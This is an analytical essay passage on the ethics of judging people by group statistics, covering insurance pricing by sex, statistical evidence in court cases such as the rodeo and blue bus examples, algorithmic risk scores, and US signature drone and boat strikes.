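In his 2026 article, Hinsch separates the fairness of a prediction procedure from the justice of the burdens that result. He considers a procedure fair only if it is reasonably accurate overall and its predictions are equally reliable for each group, so that a prediction of default, for example, is right as often for women as for men. Whether the burdens are just depends on whether they are proportionate, especially for the people they hurt most.

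If the first requirement is extended from yes-or-no predictions to prices, it favours pricing by sex. In the car insurance example, a woman who pays the €500 premium has €400 of claims and a man has €600, so the single premium is a worse guide to each person's risk than the separate premiums it replaced. On Hinsch's view, the objection to an accurate table has to be that its burdens are unjust. He does not think philosophy can determine how large a burden is too large, and leaves this to common sense and a fair political process. His account does not justify the Department's pension charge, but it requires the two sides to argue about how much the charge costs women and what it achieves. They can't settle the matter by pointing out that the charge depends on sex.

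### What the theories imply about an accurate table

The size and distribution of the burden are central to Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's harm-based theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his version gives extra weight to harms that fall on people who are already badly off. If women in Los Angeles had lower incomes than men, that counts in favour of equal pension contributions, which would have saved each woman more than they cost each man. But the theory may also favour charging men more for car insurance. In the example, the ban on pricing by sex costs each woman €100 a year and saves each man €100, so if women are already worse off, it moves money from the worse-off group to the better-off one.

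A difficulty for this theory is that one insurer's prices barely affect women's position in society. If the harm comes from the combined effect of many firms, it is unclear why any one of them has acted wrongly.

Lippert-Rasmussen also denies that failing to treat people as individuals is always wrong. He defines treating someone as an individual as using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. On this definition, the Department was not at fault for using sex, but it should also have considered smoking if it could easily have asked its employees whether they smoked. The Court suggested that men's heavier smoking explained a significant part of the gap in life expectancy.

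Scholes is not quite right to object that group statistics are no longer relevant once an employer has good evidence about an individual. In the economists' model of an employer, the best estimate of an applicant's productivity gives a tenth of the weight to the group average even when the test's reliability is 0.9. An employer who strictly followed Lippert-Rasmussen's definition would therefore have to consider that average, at least where the law allowed it.

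An accurate pension charge does not clearly violate Eidelson's requirement to give everyone's interests equal weight, just as Ruth's bank did not violate it, but the Department was inconsistent. By its own argument, it should have charged women less for the death benefit, which was worth less to them. If it considered sex when that helped men but not when it would have helped women, it may have cared more about fairness to men.

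Eidelson also connects respect for people as individuals with their autonomy, their ability to shape their lives through their choices. This gives a young man a stronger complaint about his car insurance than a woman has about the mortality table. How he drives is largely up to him, so an insurer that has his clean driving record but gives it little weight largely disregards the choices he has made. How long someone lives depends partly on choices such as whether to smoke, but it is much less under their control than how carefully they drive.

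On Hellman's view, treatment can demean people only if it comes from someone with power over them. The Department had that power over its employees, but it is not insulting to say that women live longer. To condemn the charge, Hellman would have to argue that cutting women's pay because they are women demeans them whatever the reason, given how employers have treated women in the past. That argument is plausible for a payroll deduction but much less plausible for a young man's car insurance, because men have not historically been treated as inferior drivers or inferior people in a comparable way.

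The philosopher Sophia Moreau thinks discrimination can fail to treat people as equals in several ways, each enough to make it wrong. It can help keep a group in a lower social position, with less power and respect than others. It can deny someone a good they need to participate in society as an equal. Or it can take away what she calls deliberative freedom, the freedom to decide how to live without always having to treat a trait such as one's sex as a disadvantage.

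The pension charge fits the first and last of these fairly well, because it reduced women's pay in every job at the Department. A young man who has to consider his sex when budgeting for a car has also lost some deliberative freedom. But Moreau does not think people have a right to this freedom when it would unduly set back the interests of others, and lowering his premiums would raise women's. His complaint would be stronger if he couldn't afford the insurance and lived somewhere people need a car to get to work.

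### When accuracy is part of the problem

Most of these theories agree about life insurance priced by race. Insurers' standard of actuarial fairness requires each customer's premium to match their expected claims, whatever the cause of the risk. Kassam and Marino point out that if racism has damaged Black people's health, they would pay more under this standard because of it. With a more accurate table, they would pay for more of that damage. Some US states banned higher life insurance rates for Black customers as early as the nineteenth century, as the Court noted in Manhart.

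Kassam and Marino conclude that an algorithm is racially discriminatory if its use harms marginalised people in ways that add to racial inequality. They think this can happen even if the algorithm predicts equally well for each group. For example, if a company promotes fewer Black employees because of racism, a hiring model could predict promotions equally well for everyone and still favour white applicants. Hinsch would call such a model procedurally fair but object to its results as a matter of distributive justice. He could therefore join Kassam and Marino in rejecting the model but disagree that it discriminates.

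Race-based life insurance has several features that make even an accurate generalisation objectionable. The people who pay more belong to a group with lower social standing, and earlier injustice helps to explain why they are a higher risk. They can't change their race, and many people take the higher price to mean that the group is worth less. The Los Angeles pension charge had some of these features to a lesser degree, and the women who paid it could avoid it only by leaving their jobs. On Eidelson's and Lippert-Rasmussen's accounts, a generalisation is more objectionable if the insurer fails to collect better information about individuals, or uses a trait only when doing so favours the better-off group.

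The theories lead to different conclusions when an accurate mortality table helps the disadvantaged group. Suppose a pension company used the same mortality figures to offer Black customers larger monthly payments, because on average they would receive fewer payments. Someone with a harm-based theory could welcome the offer, and so could Kassam and Marino, because it would reduce inequality. Hellman could still object that a company should not build a product on the expectation that Black people will die early. Under the reasoning in Manhart, an employer could not make the offer, because it would treat a white worker worse for being white.

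The same disagreement arises when pricing by sex disadvantages men, as it does with young male drivers. The European rule protects them as fully as it protects women, but theories concerned with subordination or with harm to the worst-off give little support for protecting them. Lawmakers may still have good reason to apply one rule to both sexes, since courts then don't have to decide which sex is worse off for each kind of insurance. But women then pay, through their premiums, for part of the damage done by male drivers.

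## Whether statistics about a group can justify harming one member

An insurer that charges a careful young man the average price for young men is not accusing him of anything. A court, however, must find that a particular person did something before making them pay damages or go to prison. Courts are reluctant to base that finding on facts about a group, even when those facts make it very likely to be true. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about whether this reluctance makes sense, and have mostly argued about it using a few invented cases.

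### Gatecrashers, prisoners and buses

In 1977 the philosopher L. J. Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom 501 got in without paying. The organiser issued no tickets, so nobody knows who paid. It sues John, one of the spectators, for the price of admission. A civil claim only has to be more likely true than not, and there is a 50.1% chance that John didn't pay. But it seems unfair to make him pay on that basis. The organiser could use the same argument to win a judgment against every spectator, including the 499 who paid.

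Even a very high probability of guilt doesn't seem to justify punishing someone based only on statistics about a group. In the prison-yard case, a camera films 100 prisoners as 99 of them attack a guard, but the picture is too blurred to identify anyone. If prosecutors pick one of the prisoners and charge him, the chance that he is guilty is 99%. Convicting him still seems wrong, even though the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, cites a survey in which over two thirds of judges equated proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" with a probability of 95% or less.

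The harm of punishing an innocent man doesn't fully explain this. If that is 50 times as bad as letting an attacker go free, a court using the formula for the bank's loans should convict whenever the probability of guilt is above 50/51, or about 98%.

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses two versions of a case about a bus that causes harm. In one, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time says that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. A finding against the company is equally likely to be mistaken in both versions, yet courts typically accept the eyewitness testimony and not the market share.

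The example comes from *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945). A Massachusetts court said that the "mathematical chances" perhaps somewhat favoured the plaintiff, but that this was not enough. Thomson points out that the plaintiff's evidence contained no statistics. The plaintiff had shown that the defendant was the only company with a franchise to run a bus line on that street. Courts are not entirely consistent. In 1980 a Michigan court held Hertz liable for damage done by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, on evidence that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks.

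### A causal link to the deed

Thomson thinks people find the evidence in these cases lacking because it has no causal connection to what the defendant is supposed to have done. In her version of the bus case, a weaving taxi forces Mrs. Smith to swerve into a parked car. She couldn't see the taxi's colour, but Red Cab operated six out of ten cabs in town that night. Red Cab's share of the cabs makes it 60% likely to be responsible, but that share neither caused the accident nor resulted from it.

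A witness who says the cab looked red would supply the connection, because the cab's colour would explain what the witness saw. Proof that Red Cab's party for its drivers that evening had turned into a drunken brawl would also supply it, because the party would help explain the accident. Evidence can also share a cause with the accident. If a drunk driver crashed a red cab four blocks further on, the same drunkenness would explain both crashes. Thomson calls evidence with such a connection individualised.

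Statistics can also be individualised evidence. A man who says an employer rejected him because of his race might show that the racial makeup of its workforce is very different from the local population's. An intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and his rejection.

Thomson uses lotteries to explain why causation should matter. Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a draw, so Alfred is 95% sure that Bert will lose. Even if Bert does lose, Alfred didn't know that he would, and was right only by luck. If Alfred had learned that the seller had torn up Bert's ticket stubs before the draw, he would have had a fact that guaranteed the result. A jury that convicts on frequencies alone is likewise right only by luck, if it is right at all. Its verdict leads directly to a penalty, and Thomson sympathises with the view that imposing a penalty on that basis is unjust.

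The problem remains even if the defendant is guilty of a lesser crime. In a hypothetical case, Tice and Simonson independently fire shotguns at Summers, and a single pellet kills him. Tice fired 95 pellets and Simonson fired five. Tice is guilty of attempted murder either way, but the only evidence for convicting him of murder is his share of the pellets.

Thomson's account fits the prison yard. The attack caused the footage, so the footage is individualised evidence that 99 men attacked a guard, but it would look the same whether or not the man on trial was one of them. The account has more difficulty with causes that come before the deed. If a deprived childhood makes theft more likely, a defendant's childhood could help to explain a theft much as the party would help to explain the accident. Yet it seems a poor reason to convict anyone. Thomson requires the causal connection to be "appropriate",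 but she gives examples of this instead of a definition.

### Whether the evidence would have been different

Enoch and colleagues ask what the court would have found if the defendant had been innocent. They call a belief sensitive if its holder would most probably not have held it had it been false. If another company's bus had caused the harm, the eyewitness would probably not have named Blue Bus, and the court would not have found against it. But Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses, so a court that relied on market share would have reached the same verdict.

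The rodeo works the same way, except with Cohen's exact numbers. If John had paid, there would have been only 500 gatecrashers, and the organiser's claim would have narrowly failed. With 502 gatecrashers, or the 990 that Enoch and colleagues use, the court would have found against John whether or not he had paid.

Sensitivity also explains a difference between two lottery players. One holds a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning and hasn't heard the result. The other had a one-in-a-thousand chance but has read the winning numbers in a newspaper, and allowing for misprints, the chance that this player won is also one in a million. Only the second player seems to know that the ticket lost, because the newspaper would probably have shown its numbers if it had won.

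Enoch and colleagues don't think this explanation justifies the law's practice. They ask readers to choose a legal system for their children to live under. In one, courts convict only on sensitive evidence. In the other, courts are less careful about the kind of evidence they use but convict fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first would mean caring more about a philosophical property of beliefs than about whether innocent children go to prison.

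Their own justification concerns incentives, and adapts an argument that the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico made about evidence of a defendant's character. John will be more inclined to pay if sneaking in makes a penalty more likely:

incentive to pay = fine × (chance of a fine if he sneaks in − chance of a fine if he pays).

Suppose admission costs $20 and the fine is $100. If the court relies on a witness who is right 70% of the time, John's incentive to pay is $100 × (0.7 − 0.3), or $40, so he should pay. If the court relies on the share of gatecrashers in the crowd, his choice makes almost no difference to the verdict, so the incentive is close to zero and he saves $20 by sneaking in. If other people reason the same way, the share of gatecrashers will rise and the statistical evidence against each of them will get stronger, much as employers' low expectations of group B lowered its training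 rate.

A prisoner who sees 99 others about to attack a guard has less reason to hold back if he expects a court to convict him whether or not he joins in. Similarly, if courts always blamed the larger of two bus companies for accidents without witnesses, the smaller one would never pay for those it caused, so it would have less reason to spend money on safety.

Enoch and colleagues accept that real incentives are more complicated. John could keep proof that he paid. Using evidence of past offences weakens the incentive to obey the law for someone who already has a record but strengthens it for someone who wants to avoid one. Evidence of motive raises a similar problem, since a motive usually exists before the person decides what to do, yet people don't usually object to such evidence. Where the incentive argument fails or other benefits outweigh it, their account gives the law no reason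 to distrust statistics.

Their account handles DNA evidence well. A match between a suspect's DNA and a crime-scene sample is statistical, but if the suspect had not committed the crime, the police would probably not have found that DNA there. Courts often accept such a match even when nothing else had pointed to the suspect.

Blome-Tillmann, in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, offers counterexamples to the causal and sensitivity accounts, and argues that both imply a court is always at fault when it convicts an innocent person. If the defendant is innocent, guilt cannot have caused the evidence against him. It also cannot be strictly true that the court would have acquitted him had he been innocent, because he was innocent and the court convicted him. Defenders of both accounts have some room to reply. Thomson requires jurors only to be sure enough that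 a causal guarantee exists, and they can be blamelessly wrong about that. The words "most probably" in the definition of sensitivity allow for a witness who is usually right but made a mistake this time.

The legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers a different condition, called safety, which requires that a court's finding could not easily have been false. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defend sensitivity against safety and repeat their doubts about whether legal policy should depend on theories of knowledge at all.

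### Knowing that someone did it

The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that legal proof requires knowledge, and that knowing something means being able to rule out the relevant alternatives. At the rodeo, one alternative is that John was among the 499 who paid. A court can't rule that out from the numbers alone, but it could with testimony from a witness who saw him climb the fence. In civil cases, where the evidence may be weaker, Moss thinks a court can know that the defendant is probably liable without knowing that the defendant is liable.

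The witness could also be mistaken, so Moss has to explain why a court may ignore that possibility but not the possibility that John paid. She relies on a moral norm, the rule of consideration, under which anyone judging a person should keep in mind that the person may be an exception to the statistics. In *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, Smartt (2020) rejects Moss's account of legal proof because it depends on this norm.

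In *Statistical Resentment*, Enoch and Spectre compare people with cars. It seems fine to buy an Asian car because Asian cars tend to be fuel-efficient, but not to choose an Asian classmate for a maths assignment because of a statistic about Asian children. Moss can say that a shopper may ignore the possibility that the car is an exception, but someone choosing a classmate may not ignore the possibility that the classmate is one. Enoch and Spectre reply that this restates the difference they wanted explained.

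### Moral stakes and belief

If the rule of consideration is a moral rule, then morality partly determines what someone can know. This is an example of moral encroachment, the view that moral stakes can raise the amount of evidence a belief needs to be justified or to count as knowledge. For example, a host's memory might be enough to justify believing that a sandwich contains no peanut butter, but it may not be enough if a guest has a dangerous peanut allergy.

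Rima Basu and Renée Jorgensen Bolinger have applied moral encroachment to racial generalisations. Enoch and Spectre describe a waiter who believes that a table of Ashkenazi Jews will tip badly, based on a statistic that Ashkenazi Jews in Israel are worse tippers. A supporter of moral encroachment can say that the waiter needs better evidence than someone predicting that a lottery ticket will lose, because a mistake would be unfair to the diners.

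Basu also argues that a belief can itself wrong someone. She and Mark Schroeder give the example of a man with a history of alcohol problems who has been sober for eight months. At a reception, someone spills wine on his sleeve, and when he gets home his wife smells it and concludes he has been drinking. Basu and Schroeder think her belief wrongs him, even though the smell is real evidence. Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, distinguish this claim from moral encroachment, which concerns how much evidence a belief needs and doesn't imply that the belief wrongs anyone.

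Many philosophers object that evidence alone should determine what people believe. The unfairness of misjudging the diners is not evidence about how they will tip. If the statistic is accurate and the waiter knows nothing else about them, ignoring it will make his expectations less accurate. A supporter of moral encroachment might let him be 70% confident that they will tip badly, as long as he doesn't flatly believe it. But Enoch and Spectre think that even believing this table will probably tip badly seems objectionable, so distinguishing confidence from belief may not remove the conflict between morality and evidence.

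They also doubt that moral stakes can explain what is wrong with statistics in particular. High stakes call for stronger evidence, but some statistics are very strong evidence. Their main example is a workplace where almost everyone speaks ill of colleagues behind their backs. Resenting a particular colleague on that basis seems absurd, although resenting one because of a reliable but fallible report might be justified. Praise based on statistics is odd in the same way, even though it wrongs nobody. If most analytic philosophers had the courage to speak truth to power, it would still be ridiculous to praise two of them for it without knowing anything about what they had done.

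On another view, the waiter may expect a bad tip but wrongs the diners if he gives them worse service. This view easily explains the sandwich example. The host can be 98% sure that the sandwich contains no peanut butter and still refuse to serve it, because how sure he must be before acting depends on how bad a mistake would be. But the view can't explain the workplace example, since the resentment seems inappropriate even if nobody acts on it. Enoch and Spectre conclude that there may be no single explanation for all these cases.

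### The cost of refusing statistics

Perhaps courts should accept good statistics. The eyewitness's evidence is also statistical in a sense, because about 30 of every 100 buses she identifies as Blue Bus buses belong to someone else. A court that believes her relies on how often such identifications are right, just as a court that uses market share relies on how many of the buses belong to Blue Bus.

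Thomson accepts that all evidence may be statistical in this sense. A juror's confidence that the cab's colour caused the witness's impression may depend on how often people mistake colours. But the juror uses those frequencies to judge whether a causal link exists, whereas Red Cab's share of the taxis doesn't suggest one. The two kinds of evidence therefore still differ, but this doesn't show that the difference justifies tolerating more mistakes.

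In the rodeo case, a court makes 499 mistakes if it finds against everyone and 501 if it finds against nobody. In the prison yard case, convicting everyone punishes one innocent man, while convicting nobody leaves 99 attackers unpunished. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), an article in the Florida State University Law Review, agrees with Enoch and colleagues that considerations about knowledge that are unrelated to accuracy don't neatly show that statistics are insufficient for legal responsibility. The incentive argument is a more direct reply to the sceptic than the others because, according to it, accepting such evidence would lead to more gatecrashing and more attacks.

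Refusing to rely on statistics can also be unfair to victims. Ross (2021) argues in *Justice in epistemic gaps* that courts should sometimes impose liability on statistics alone, using examples from pharmaceutical and industrial negligence in which any of several companies could have caused the harm. In the well-known drug case *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), many companies had sold DES, which harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy, and the plaintiff couldn't identify which one had made her mother's pills. California's Supreme Court held that each manufacturer she sued should pay according to its market share unless it could show that it hadn't made those pills.

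Under this rule, Blue Bus would pay 70% of the damages for every accident caused by an unidentified bus, and its competitors would pay the other 30%. If accidents were proportional to the number of buses, each company would pay roughly for the harm its own buses caused, but a company that drove more safely than the rest would pay too much. Courts can divide money this way, but they can't sensibly give each prisoner in the yard 99% of a sentence for an attack that all but one of them joined.

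### Putting the test to a classifier

Courts in the United States use software to help decide on bail, sentences and parole. Castro (2019), in *What's Wrong with Machine Bias*, raises a puzzle about such systems. They reproduce patterns of wrongful discrimination in their training data, but their judgements are well supported by evidence. If it is wrong to judge people by statistics, many apparently harmless judgements are wrong too. Enoch and Spectre point out that a doctor would be negligent not to use statistics when diagnosing a patient.

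One possible answer is that using a score against someone wrongs them if the score would have been just as high had they been innocent. Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to look for people who hide income, and stops payments to anyone who scores 60 or more. The model adds points for living in certain postcodes, for being born abroad, and for wages that appear in tax records but not on the claim. All four people in the table are hiding income.

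| | Dora | Emil | Farah | Gus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for postcode and country of birth | 65 | 0 | 35 | 65 |
| Points for undeclared wages in tax records | 0 | 65 | 30 | 30 |
| Score | 65 | 65 | 65 | 95 |
| Score if the person had declared everything | 65 | 0 | 35 | 65 |
| Payments would have stopped anyway? | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Dora and Emil have the same score, and it may be equally accurate for people like each of them. But Emil's score depends on what he did, while Dora's depends entirely on features fixed by group membership, so she would have lost her payments even if she had been honest. The test should be whether honesty would have changed the decision as well as the score. Honesty would have cut Gus's score by 30 points, but the agency would still have stopped his payments.

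To apply the test, the agency needs to know which features would have been different if this person had behaved differently. That depends on causes, not just correlations, so the agency can't learn it from precision or error rates. Zip codes helped Ruth's bank somewhat in telling good borrowers from bad ones, but no borrower's address would have changed if that borrower had been more or less likely to repay.

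A feature can also describe someone's conduct without depending on whether they are guilty. Frequent changes of address may be more common among people who hide income. But a claimant who moves often because her landlords keep selling the homes she rents would move just as often whether or not she was hiding income.

A decision based on features that depend on whether a person is guilty can still be too inaccurate if the base rate of guilt is low. Suppose 1% of claimants hide income, and a check of tax records catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of honest claimants. About 85% of the people it flags will be honest.

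The test is harder to apply to predictions. A defendant's record today can't depend on whether he commits a crime next year, so his score might well be the same if he weren't going to commit one. Thomson's account allows more predictive evidence, because an addiction could explain both his past thefts and a future one. But holding a future offence against someone may be objectionable for other reasons. Enoch and Spectre think it is inappropriate to resent a person for something they haven't yet done, even with good evidence about that individual.

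In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2021), Jorgensen, who earlier published as Bolinger, proposes a condition that suits predictions better. On her account, the right to be treated as an individual allows statistical prediction, but people must be able to anticipate which facts law enforcement will use as predictors and to avoid them through their choices. Her account also counts against using unchosen traits, or features that reflect distributive injustice. A well-publicised rule that counts past convictions could meet the first requirement, since people can avoid committing crimes, but a rule that counts country of birth could not.

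Arrest records are a difficult case because an arrest depends on police activity as well as the suspect's conduct. If the police stop people more often in one neighbourhood, an innocent person there is more likely to have an arrest record than an innocent person elsewhere. An arrest record is then a weaker sign of guilt in the heavily policed neighbourhood, even if it predicts future arrests well in both places.

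Insensitivity is a fault in some well-evidenced scores, but identifying it doesn't fully solve Castro's puzzle. A diagnosis based only on how common a disease is among people like the patient is also insensitive, since the doctor would have made the same diagnosis if the patient had been healthy. But the doctor uses the statistic to help the patient, whereas a judge who refuses bail detains the defendant to protect other people.

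## Signature strikes by the United States, 2008 to 2026

A judge can later release a defendant who was refused bail because of a misleading statistic, but a killing can't be undone. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States began killing suspected members of al-Qaeda and allied groups in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen, often with missiles fired from drones. From 2008, it frequently did so without knowing who they were.

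### Names and patterns

In a signature strike, officials attack people whose names they don't know, because those people's behaviour or other characteristics fit a pattern that officials associate with militants. In a personality strike, they decide to kill a particular person and then look for him.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller wrote in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'* (2013) that the vast majority of American drone attacks were signature strikes. He cites a Reuters report about 500 "militants" who died in drone attacks between 2008 and 2010. Only 8% of them were leaders or organisers whose identities officials could have known beforehand. He also cites an American official who said in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes. If that is right, the patterns did pick out some of the people the government was looking for. But the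 official's comparison leaves out how many other people died in the same strikes, which is also needed to judge how precise the patterns were.

The practice began in early 2008 under President George W. Bush. Until then, American forces had to confirm a suspected leader's identity before attacking in Pakistan's tribal areas, according to a New York Times report quoted on the geographer Derek Gregory's blog, Geographical Imaginations. The new rules let them attack, for example, a convoy that looked like those of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, if they judged the risk to civilians to be low. Barack Obama objected when the CIA's deputy director first told him that the agency could see many "military-age males" linked to terrorist activity but didn't necessarily know who they were. He still let the strikes continue in Pakistan and authorised them in Yemen in April 2012. The government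 kept its criteria secret, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from unnamed officials.

### How surveillance produced a signature

Many signature strikes followed long surveillance of the target. Drones filmed a house, a vehicle or a group of men, and analysts used phone records to work out who was in contact with whom. From the footage and records they built a "pattern of life", a picture of where people went, what they carried and whom they met, and compared it with what they expected of militants. Geographical Imaginations mentions algorithms that helped pick out individual movements and networks of contacts, but does not describe software choosing whom to attack.

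Some of the best-documented mistakes happened in Afghanistan, where American troops were fighting on the ground and the legal position was less disputed than in Pakistan or Yemen. In Uruzgan province in 2010, a drone crew in Nevada followed three vehicles for about three hours while a special forces unit was operating several miles away. The crew mistook cylindrical objects for rifles and adolescents for military-age males, and took the passengers' praying as a sign that they were Taliban. Helicopters then attacked, killing at least 23 people. The crew recognised only afterwards that the victims were civilians, including women and children.

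An observation is evidence that someone is a militant only to the extent that it is more common among militants than among other people. Almost everyone in rural Afghanistan prays, so seeing people pray should hardly have changed the crew's estimate. The crew interpreted each ambiguous sight to fit what they already suspected, then treated it as further evidence.

Even when officials know a target's name, they may attack the wrong person if they find him through a proxy. In September 2010, aircraft attacked a convoy in Takhar province to kill Muhammad Amin, a Taliban official. They killed Zabet Amanullah and nine others who were working on a parliamentary candidate's election campaign. Kate Clark, who investigated the attack for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, concluded that special forces had mistaken Amanullah for Amin because they relied too much on phone data. "We were not tracking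 the names," one of her sources said, "we were targeting the telephones." The NATO-led force in Afghanistan insisted that it had killed the right man.

The journalist Gareth Porter, whom Gregory also quotes, argued that this kind of mistake was inherent in the method. Analysts mapped networks by counting calls and visits, which showed that two people were in contact but not why. A campaign worker or a cousin who often phoned a militant could look like a member of his group.

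### Counting the dead

In 2012 the New York Times reported that, when counting civilian deaths, the Obama administration treated every military-age male in a strike zone as a combatant unless explicit intelligence proved him innocent after his death. Heller quotes the report in *Signature Strikes* (2012), a post on the blog Opinio Juris.

Suppose that two campaigns each kill 100 men, and that later intelligence clears 5% of those who weren't militants.

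| | Accurate campaign | Inaccurate campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Militants killed | 80 | 20 |
| Other men killed | 20 | 80 |
| Other men cleared later | 1 | 4 |
| Men counted as combatants | 99 | 96 |
| Reported precision | 99% | 96% |
| True precision | 80% | 20% |

In general, if p is the true precision and c is the chance that intelligence later clears a man who wasn't a militant,

reported precision = 1 − c(1 − p).

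When c is small, the reported figure is close to 100% whatever p is. An official who checks the campaign's record will see almost no false positives, because the counting rule has reclassified them as successes. In signature strikes, c is likely to be especially small, because clearing a dead man requires finding out who he was, and the people who ordered the strike didn't know his identity when they ordered it.

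If officials use the same record to decide which signatures work, a bad signature will look like a good one, because under the counting rule each mistaken killing counts as evidence for it. The employer who never hires from group B has a similar problem, but only lacks evidence against its belief.

The officials who defended the method called it simple logic. They argued that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda figure, were "probably up to no good". This may often have been true, but the officials were guessing the share of militants among the dead, which a count is supposed to measure.

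Readers of Heller's post raised two reasonable cautions. The first was that the Times relied on anonymous officials, who might have described a secret document inexactly. Heller replied that the government could not use its own secrecy to deflect criticism. The second was that the rule covered how to count people after a strike, not whom to attack, so commanders could have chosen targets carefully and counted them badly. That is right, but if commanders did choose carefully, no one could tell from the official count.

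Outside estimates were higher and much less certain. The Intercept (2018) cited estimates by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that American targeted killings in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia since 2001 had killed between 4,100 and 6,200 people, including 600 to 1,250 thought to be civilians. That puts the civilian share between about 10% and 30%. The estimates combine personality and signature strikes, so they don't show how accurate the signatures were.

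### Which signatures the law accepts

The United States justified its strikes as self-defence against armed attack, which the UN Charter allows. Heller argues that this isn't enough, because a state acting in self-defence must still obey the rules about whom it may kill. In an armed conflict, the central rule is the principle of distinction, under which attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians and may target civilians only while those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting.

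Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about that person's status. The rule does not demand certainty or specify how much doubt is too much. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. The United States never ratified the Protocol, which mainly governs wars between states. Since 2023, however, the Pentagon's law of war manual has directed commanders to presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise. The 2012 counting method applied the opposite presumption to men who had already been killed.

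Heller sorted the signatures that officials and journalists had described into three categories.

| Legal status | Examples | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Planning attacks, transporting weapons for al-Qaeda, handling explosives | The conduct is part of the fighting or shows that the person has a role in it |
| Inadequate | Being a military-age male in an area of known terrorist activity, consorting with known militants | Civilians fit these descriptions too, and fitting them is not taking part in the fighting |
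| Possibly adequate | Armed men travelling towards a conflict, "facilitators" | It depends on further facts, such as which side the men are joining or what the facilitator does |

Some of these signatures required further facts before an attack, and he thought the United States was unlikely to have them. A drone's camera can show that armed men are driving north, but not whom they mean to fight.

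The classification depends on correct observation. Handling explosives is an adequate signature, but a man loading sacks of fertiliser may appear to be doing so. An attack can go wrong because the signature doesn't distinguish fighters from civilians or because someone misreads what is on the screen, and in Uruzgan both happened.

### Uniforms, conduct and demographic traits

Defenders of signature strikes can point out that soldiers have rarely known the names of the people they kill. An infantryman shoots at someone because of a uniform, or because that person is shooting at him. On this view, the personality strike is the unusual case, and it would be absurd to require an army to identify each enemy by name before firing. Militants who dress as civilians also make it harder to tell them from civilians, and it seems perverse for the law to reward them for this.

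The comparison works well for conduct but badly for age, sex and place. If a drone crew watches a man bury a bomb in a road, his name adds nothing important to the case for attacking him. A soldier wears a uniform because he is a soldier, but a 25-year-old man living in Waziristan would have the same age, sex and home if he had never met a militant. The number of gatecrashers at a rodeo is poor evidence against one spectator for the same reason, which is why courts ask for individualised evidence. A uniform also gives its wearer fair warning that the enemy may shoot at him, and he can surrender or sometimes take it off, whereas a civilian can't change his age or sex.

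Many signatures fall between a uniform and a demographic trait. Scott Englund gives the examples of being seen with weapons in a place that terrorists are known to visit and communicating with known terrorists. Both are behaviors, but in a region where many men own rifles, carrying one may be weak evidence that a man is a militant, and a shopkeeper may talk to militants because they are his customers. Critics therefore have a stronger argument if they ask how much a signature depends on being a fighter than if they object to every strike on an unnamed person.

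Militants are to blame for hiding among civilians, which may make a civilian's death partly their fault. But this does little to defend signature strikes, because the civilian did nothing to forfeit the protection of being presumed a civilian.

### The "near certainty" standard

In 2013 the Obama administration adopted stricter rules for strikes outside areas of active hostilities. According to *Stephen Miller’s hard-line Mexico strategy morphed into deadly boat strikes* (2025), a Washington Post investigation republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, forces could kill only when capture wasn't feasible and either the target posed a continuing, imminent threat or the strike would prevent an attack on Americans. They needed "near certainty" that the target belonged to a terrorist organisation and that no civilians were present. Todd Huntley, a former military lawyer who advised special operations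 forces, said this typically took confirmation from two sources of intelligence.

Nobody attached a probability to "near certainty", and surveillance could make officials nearly certain without good reason. In January 2015 an American strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan-Pakistani border killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. President Obama said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had led officials to believe no civilians were there. But hostages who are never let outside do not appear in a pattern of life, so more hours of the same video would not have made much difference.

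The first Trump administration lowered the standard for identifying targets to "reasonable certainty". A former senior officer told the Post that the military kept applying the stricter standard. The Biden administration formally restored it.

### The order to attack boats

On September 2, 2025, American forces attacked a speedboat in the Caribbean and killed all 11 people aboard. The attack began a campaign against boats that the second Trump administration says are smuggling drugs. In July, the president had signed a secret directive authorising lethal force against 24 criminal groups, which the administration calls "designated terrorist organizations". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then issued an order to the military on August 5.

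Officials who described the order to the Post said forces need reasonable certainty that the adult males aboard a boat are members of a listed group or affiliated with one, and near certainty that no women, children or civilians are present. They said forces do not have to identify anyone aboard.

Those two standards seem to conflict. A man with no connection to a listed group is a civilian, so near certainty that there are no civilians on a boat would seem to require near certainty about each man. The order makes sense only if a man stops counting as a civilian once officials are reasonably certain about him. If officials read it that way, they need less evidence to kill someone if he is an adult man. A missile also hits everyone on the boat, so the doubts about each man add up. If officials were 80% sure that each of four men was affiliated, and those doubts were independent, the chance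 that all four were affiliated would be only 41%. Doubts about men on the same boat are probably related, so the real figure would be higher, but still below 80% unless the four were certain to be either all affiliated or all unaffiliated.

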